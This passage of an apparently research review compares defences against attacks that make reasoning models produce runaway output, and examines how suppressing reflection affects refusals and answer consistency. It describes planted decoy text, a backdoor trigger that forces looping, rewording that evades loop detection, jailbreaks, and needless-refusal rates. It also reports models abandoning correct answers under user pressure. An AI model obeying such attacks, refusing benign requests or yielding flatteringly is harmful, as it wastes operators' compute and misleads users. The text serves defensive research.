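| Output limit of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 3.0% | 30.0 ms | 71.3 |
| Reasoning monitor (judge model) | 6.2 | 5.9% | 31.4 ms | 67.5 |
| Loop detection | 9.1 | 9.2% | 39.6 ms | 58.6 |
| Per-user rate limits | 16.4 | 16.3% | 42.9 ms | 56.0 |
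| Early termination | 26.0 | 43.8% | 68.0 ms | 44.2 |

Of the controls tested, the output limit used the least cache memory and kept generation fastest, and it tied with the monitor for the fewest running requests. Only a control that gave less trusted accounts lower priority had a shorter wait for the first token, at 27.0 ms. Rate limits hardly helped, because each attack request uses a lot of resources, so the attacker doesn't need to send many.

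Early termination, which relied on self-doubt markers and length, appears to have made everything worse, but a check using Little's law suggests a problem with the measurements. The law says that the average number of requests running equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each takes. One attack request arrived about every 30 seconds. At 60.3 tokens a second, even a full 16,384-token response takes 272 seconds, so about nine attack requests should run at once. Ordinary requests of GSM8K length would add about two. The total of 11 is well below the reported 17.4. With early termination, the same calculation gives at most 15, even if no request was ever aborted, compared with the reported 26.0. For the output limit, it gives 5.6, close to the reported 6.2.

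The larger figures may be peaks rather than averages, or the traffic may have been heavier than described. The reported effect of loop detection is also doubtful, because it blocked only three accounts, for ten minutes each. If the attacker used all 20 accounts equally, this removed about 3% of the attack traffic, far too little to cut the load almost in half. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the output limit than for any ranking of the other controls.

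Blocking accounts can also punish the victims of an attack. When an attacker plants text in a web page, innocent users' requests trigger the long responses, and the monitor would block those users for ten minutes. Kumar and colleagues tested existing defences against decoy puzzles planted this way and concluded that the defences were largely ineffective or made the model worse at its task.

### Mitigations against the Deadlock Attack

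The Deadlock Attack is harder to counter with instructions because the attacker has altered the model. Zhang and colleagues (a different group from RADAR's) tested CoD, CCoT and NoThinking against it, the last of which makes the model skip the marked reasoning section. With each defence, every triggered response from all four models on GSM8K still reached the 4,000-token limit.

The researchers explain that the trigger acts directly on the model's reasoning, whatever the prompt asks for. This may also explain why NoThinking fails, since the altered token makes "Wait" and "But" likely after a full stop or question mark, including in the answer section. The researchers suggest finding the altered token and training the model to forget it.

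They also consider a detector for repeated text, but object that it would slow every request and that a better attack could avoid literal repetition. The speed objection is weak for a simple counter, which needs far less computation than the model. Chatter Attack supports the second objection, since its rewording got past loop detection more than 95% of the time.

The experiments do not test a ban on reflection words. Such a test would be more revealing than any of these, because the attack works by making those words more likely. If the trigger gave "Wait" a probability of 0.99, TIP's penalty of 3 would lower it only to 0.83, and the rule that removes hesitant uses of "Wait" would have no effect. NoWait's ban would remove the word completely. The model might then finish normally or express doubt in another way.

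### Plain limits and early stopping

Unlike any suppression method, an output limit works against every attack, including future ones. A limit of 4,096 tokens would keep the average output under Chatter Attack on GSM8K shorter than CoD, CCoT or PD3F did, and would cut off few ordinary answers, which normally take 424 tokens.

RADAR also compares poorly with lowering the token limit. Reducing the limit from 16,384 to about 12,000 tokens would remove as much looping text as RADAR did, even if the responses that RADAR kept from looping contained no text. A lower limit would also not need a detector or access to attention weights.

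A token limit cuts off long answers to hard problems as well as attacks. The undefended Qwen3 models averaged between 12,700 and 18,100 tokens on AIME, so a 12,000-token limit would cut off many of those answers, and a 4,096-token limit nearly all of them. An operator can reduce the damage by setting a low limit for some services, such as customer support, and a high one for others, such as mathematics. A cut-off response also gives the user no answer, whereas a defence that breaks a loop might produce one. RADAR's tests report accuracy only for ordinary questions, so they don't measure how often this happens.

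Early stopping is meant to get an answer from the model before it reaches the limit. *To Think or Not to Think*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, proposes Monitoring of Thought, in which a small model or a set of rules checks the trace as it grows. When the monitor judges the reasoning sufficient, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token. This needs less access to the model than Attention Realignment, and it ends the trace instead of only making the next doubt less likely.

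When the same researchers made models skip their reasoning completely, an extreme case of stopping too early, both output length and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 80%. The loss of accuracy depends on how hard the questions are. In a related experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 to skip its reasoning whenever a trigger phrase appeared. This cut its output by about 90% on both MATH-500 and AIME, but relative accuracy fell by 28% on MATH-500 and 71% on the harder AIME. A stopping rule that seems to have little effect on accuracy on easy questions could therefore reduce it substantially on hard ones.

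It makes sense for most services to start with an output limit suited to the task and add early stopping if the limit has to be high. Suppression is worth adding only if it saves more tokens than a slightly lower limit would, for the same loss of quality in ordinary answers. RADAR's published results don't show that it does.

### Attackers who know the defence

The RADAR experiments don't include an adaptive attacker, who would know the defence and design the attack around it. The attacks that Zhang and colleagues call targeted are aimed at the undefended model. Several of RADAR's developers helped to create RECUR, so they had the expertise to try an adaptive attack. The Chatter and Deadlock experiments can't provide the missing evidence, because they test neither word suppression nor changes to attention.

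Miao and colleagues came closest to an adaptive test, but with a much simpler defence, which blocked any IP address that sent three consecutive requests with outputs of more than 5,000 tokens. With a single address, the attacker's load fell from 17.4 running requests to 7.4. When the attacker rotated addresses, the load rose to 19.3. Despite doubts about these measurements, this obvious change seems to have removed the defence's whole benefit.

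A convincing test of a suppression defence would let the attacker search for new inputs while the defence is running, with full knowledge of its rules and thresholds. The attacker should have at least the search budget of the original attack, in which Miao and colleagues used 3,000 optimisation steps to find a 20-token string for the undefended model. Reusing that string against a new defence would only show whether the defence stops an attack that wasn't designed to get past it.

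The attacks used to test a defence should depend on how it works. Tests of a word ban should include doubt expressed in other words and other languages. Tests of a detector should measure how much text an attacker can obtain while keeping the score below the trigger threshold. Tests of Attention Realignment should check whether an attack can prolong reasoning while the attention pattern stays close to normal. In every case the main result should be the total computation used, including any probes and monitoring, because a defence that turns loops into long, varied rambling would still score well on loop rate alone. Each defence should also be compared with a plain output limit that lowers accuracy on ordinary questions by the same amount.

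Researchers should also test whether an attacker can trigger the defence. Someone might plant text in a document to stop the model from checking its work, so that a user gets a worse answer. This concern is realistic because Zhu and colleagues found short strings that made models skip their reasoning without any change to their weights. On MATH-500, these strings lowered accuracy by 27% to 59%, depending on the model.

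Even if a defence passed all these tests, attackers could still simply send difficult questions. A model can use more than 10,000 tokens of useful reasoning on a real competition problem, and a detector of excessive reflection should not flag it. Only prices, quotas or output limits can control the cost of such requests.

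## Effects on refusals and on resistance to pressure from users

A reasoning trace may include a check on whether the model should answer a request. Suppressing self-doubt could remove that check and let a harmful answer through. It could also prevent a harmful answer, because a trace sometimes moves from refusing to complying. No published experiment appears to compare refusals before and after reflection suppression, so the evidence is indirect.

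### How much the trace affects refusals

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly disguised to get past safety training, and 2,885 benign prompts, mostly chosen because they look harmful. Four classifiers judged whether each final response was a refusal. The two error rates were harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that the model answered, and needless refusal, the share of benign prompts that it refused.

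A simple classifier that read the model's activations at the first token of the reasoning trace predicted whether the model would refuse or comply with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. The word itself was almost no help in predicting the outcome. This fits *First Token Matters* (2026), which found that openings such as "Okay" dominated whether or not the model later refused.

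Ri and colleagues also cut traces off at 20% of their length and sampled eight answers from each. The eight answers mostly agreed on whether to refuse, which the researchers take as evidence that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome. But if the models answered directly from the shortened trace, as the description suggests, the test can't show this. All eight answers could comply at 20% and all eight could refuse at the end, with perfect agreement at both points.

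In a comparison of models with and without reasoning, turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. Three models complied more often with both harmful and benign requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) likewise reports more misaligned responses from four Qwen3 models with reasoning on. A defence that shortens reasoning traces might therefore make some models refuse more often and others less, but turning reasoning off removes far more than reflection, so the effects may differ.

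### Counting reversals within a trace

To study individual reversals, Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts. Three language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. An oscillation is a change from one leaning to the other. For each oscillation, the researchers cut the trace at the last sentence with the old leaning and again at the last sentence with the new one, then sampled 100 answers from each cut. The effect is

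$$\Delta = s\,(q_{\text{post}} - q_{\text{pre}})$$

where $q$ is the share of refusals, and $s$ is $+1$ for a move towards refusal and $-1$ for a move towards compliance. If the model writes that a request looks dangerous and refusals rise from 30% to 70%, $\Delta$ is 0.4. An oscillation is "meaningful" if the change in refusals is statistically significant.

Between 15% and 34% of traces contained an oscillation, and 71% to 92% of oscillations had no significant effect. Depending on the model, there were 0.09 to 0.19 meaningful oscillations per trace. A defence that removed all of these and changed nothing else would affect at most about one trace in five. It could raise or lower harmful compliance, because oscillations occur in both directions. The method could also miss checks whose effects are small or appear only after further reasoning.

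The reasoning trace may matter more when an attacker has already weakened refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), steering a model's activations towards compliance produced about 40% compliance, and also suppressing the reasoning trace raised this to 70%.

### Defences that add safety text

Ri and colleagues tested three inference-time defences against harmful requests. All three add safety reflection, and none suppresses reflection words. SafePath starts the trace with "Let's think about safety first." PSR prompts the model every 32 tokens to judge whether its text is harmful, and regenerates the last passage if the answer is yes. When entropy drops sharply, SafeRemind inserts a reminder that begins "Wait, let me think again", the kind of opening that NoWait is meant to prevent. Each cell in the table below gives harmful compliance, then needless refusal.

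| Model | No defence | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9%, 6.0% | 86.9%, 6.1% | 80.8%, 11.0% | 68.2%, 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6%, 21.2% | 38.0%, 43.5% | 32.5%, 44.9% | 30.7%, 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3%, 38.5% | 32.7%, 70.6% | 33.3%, 70.4% | 31.9%, 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5%, 44.9% | 29.8%, 42.7% | 21.3%, 49.2% | 22.5%, 48.8% |

No defence reduced both harmful compliance and needless refusal on any model. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, harmful compliance fell by more than needless refusal rose, but Phi-4-Reasoning refused benign requests more often than harmful ones with every defence. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that SafePath also raised the needless refusal rate of a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 from 1.6% to 41.2%.

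The defences also reduced oscillations in 22 of 24 comparisons. The comparisons cover three defences, four models and two counts (all oscillations and meaningful ones), so they are not 24 separate experiments. Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences suppress what little deliberation there was. Another possibility is that a reminder settles the outcome early and leaves nothing to reverse, which would be harmless if the outcome were right. Either way, these defences added reflection, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a defence removed it.

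Reflection can also prevent needless refusals. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that training models to reflect on safety before answering reduced such refusals without making the models less safe. Suppressing reflection could therefore make a model refuse more benign requests, even if it complied with harmful requests just as often.

### How ReasoningGuard adds a check

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningGuard*, a different group from NoWait's, use attention to decide where to insert a safety reflection. The software examines a window of at most 25 tokens at the start of the trace. For each token $j$, it averages the attention from the $Z$ later tokens in the window over the $H$ heads of the last layer:

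$$\bar{a}_j = \frac{1}{HZ}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i>j} A_h[i,j]$$

According to the researchers, the token with the highest average marks the point where the model stops restating the request and starts working on it. Straight after this token, the software inserts a phrase that begins with "Wait", includes an instruction to be responsible and ends with "should I even be answering this?" It samples ten continuations and keeps the one whose tokens attend most to the phrase, giving later tokens more weight.

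The effect on refusals depends on where the phrase is inserted. On R1-Llama-8B, inserting it at the start led to many more needless refusals. When it was inserted after the first sentence, the model complied with 45% of SorryBench's harmful requests, compared with 16% when it was inserted at the point chosen using attention.

The table below gives averages over six safety tests and three sets of ordinary questions. Four of the safety tests used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training).

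| Model | Harmful final answers, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 46.4% → 4.6% | 71.6% → 67.5% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 41.8% → 5.7% | 70.2% → 68.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 38.1% → 7.5% | 79.5% → 78.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 38.9% → 4.4% | 82.1% → 80.9% |

These are large safety gains, but five of the six tests appear to count an answer as harmful only if it gets the worst score on a five-point scale. The method was also less effective on other models. QwQ-32B still complied with 36.4% of SorryBench requests, down from 52.3%. Accuracy fell by more than the average in two cases, from 92.9% to 84.5% on MATH-500 for R1-Qwen-7B and from 52% to 44% on GPQA-Diamond for R1-Llama-8B. Each test seems to have had only about 100 questions, so these losses are uncertain.

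The phrase can work without the word "Wait". On R1-Llama-8B, a version that began "Let me pause" also reduced the average harmfulness of final answers to 1.00, the lowest possible score, from 2.60 with no phrase. Even an irrelevant remark about a good restaurant reduced it to 1.78, so interrupting the trace may account for part of the benefit.

### Where suppression could interfere

NoWait's ban on "Wait" wouldn't stop ReasoningGuard from inserting the word, because the software adds it directly instead of sampling it, but the ban would affect what the model writes next. One safe continuation that Wang and colleagues publish begins "Hmm, maybe I should just say I can't help with that", and NoWait bans both "hmm" and "maybe". Another begins "I think I should probably decline", which NoWait would allow.

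The ban could also make some answers safer. Wang and colleagues show ten continuations for one request about poisoning someone. Three contain "wait", and in all three the word begins a move towards answering, for example by suggesting that the user might be writing fiction. "But" introduces moves both towards and away from answering. These few examples can't establish which direction is more common, but they show that removing doubt doesn't necessarily remove caution.

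Steering may conflict with ReasoningGuard more directly, because SEAL pushes the model away from reflection however it is worded. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) found that steering inhibits reflection more easily than it induces it, so inserting a safety phrase might not overcome SEAL. Attention Realignment could weaken attention to any words that the safety phrase shares with the request. On short requests, however, RADAR's first check comes after ReasoningGuard has chosen its continuation.

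ReasoningGuard also resembles Chatter Attack in that it places a doubting phrase near the start of the trace and favours text that keeps attending to it. On ordinary questions this didn't cause runaway checking. Average reasoning length fell from about 4,000 to 3,700 tokens on R1-Qwen-7B and rose from 4,300 to 4,400 on R1-Llama-8B. But a detector of excessive reflection might still flag the phrase as an attack. An operator who uses both defences should exclude the inserted phrase from any count of reflection words and delay suppression until the model has responded to it.

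Some safety checks turn into loops. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), attackers forbade the usual wording of a refusal, and several traces kept alternating between the safety rules and the attacker's instructions. It would be reasonable for a loop detector to intervene, but breaking the loop could lead to either a refusal or a harmful answer.

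Methods that force the reasoning to end carry a separate risk of weakening refusals. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in some poorly aligned models, an internal signal of refusal stays strong through most of the reasoning trace, then drops sharply at the tokens that close the trace. Koh and colleagues' attention bias strengthens the influence of the end-of-thinking token, so it could plausibly make this drop worse.

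### Repeated challenges from users

Doubt can also come from a user who disputes a correct answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models on 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model's first answer was right, they challenged it over eight more rounds, with the challenges in random order. Two of the challenges, "Are you sure?" and a demand to think again, contained no new claim. In others, they suggested a wrong answer, claimed expertise, cited majority opinion or insulted the model.

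The main score adds up the correct rounds with weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2$ and so on. Because $\gamma$ is below ½, an early failure lowers the score more than failures in all later rounds combined. Eight of the nine models, all but Claude 4.5, scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, an older conventional model and the only baseline. The differences were small to moderate. DeepSeek-R1's was barely significant ($p = 0.046$), and its average accuracy under challenge, 89.9%, was below GPT-4o's 91.3%. The models also differ from GPT-4o in many ways besides reasoning, so testing the same model with reasoning on and off would better show whether reasoning makes a model more consistent.

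Li and colleagues attribute 338 of 1,347 failures (25%) to self-doubt and almost as many to social conformity. However, the total seems to count some conversations twice. The models changed a correct answer in 1,108 conversations, and four of the five failure types add up to exactly that number. The fifth, "reasoning fatigue", has 239 cases, and for every model its count matches the number of conversations that kept switching between right and wrong answers. Without those 239 cases, self-doubt accounts for 31% of failures.

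The label also depends on the type of challenge. A failure can count as self-doubt only if it follows one of the two challenges that offer no new claim, but it can count as social conformity after any of three. Per type of challenge, self-doubt caused only slightly more failures than adopting a suggested wrong answer (169 versus 155).

Suppression might help a model keep a correct answer after "Are you sure?" by making "let me reconsider" less likely. This is an inference, since the study tested no such defence. It's less clear why suppression would help when the user suggests a wrong answer, because a model can adopt it without expressing any doubt. Suppression could also prevent recovery. In 55% of the conversations in which a model abandoned its correct answer, it later returned to that answer and kept it, which a ban on reconsidering might have prevented. The study also can't measure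 the harm of stubbornness, because a model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score.

Basing suppression on confidence, as CGRS does, may not solve this. Li and colleagues tried adding confidence scores to the conversation, which had helped conventional models but didn't help reasoning models. Confidence averaged 93.5% and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. They attribute this to overconfidence caused by long reasoning. Their formula probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because it averages over the fixed words "The correct answer:" as well as the option letter. If the four fixed tokens each have a probability of 1, a score of 93.5% means the letter's probability is only $0.935^5$, or 71%. This doesn't explain the poor AUC, since rescaling the scores wouldn't change their order. CGRS measures certainty differently,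 so it may be less affected.

### Testing suppression directly

The closest published comparison is *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which tests compression methods such as pruning and quantization. These methods rarely increased refusals, and models often seemed safer only because they tried to answer harmful requests and failed. A study of suppression should therefore count refusals separately from failed attempts.

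Researchers could test each model on the same harmful and benign prompts under five conditions: no defence, a sham intervention, a word ban, steering and Attention Realignment. The models should include Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, because reasoning changed their refusals in opposite directions. If 10% of outcomes changed between conditions and there was no true rise in harmful compliance, Ri and colleagues' 2,500 harmful prompts would give an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of about 1.6 percentage points. Running each defence with and without ReasoningGuard would show whether the two interfere with each other.

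A second experiment could isolate the effect of a single check. Researchers would stop reasoning traces just before a reflection word, continue each one 100 times with the word allowed and 100 times with it banned, let the reasoning finish, and compare refusal rates. Unlike the oscillation test, this would capture delayed effects.

To test resistance to pressure from users, researchers should challenge a model's wrong first answers with valid objections, as well as its right ones with false objections. A useful defence would make models keep more of their correct answers without making them correct fewer of their mistakes.
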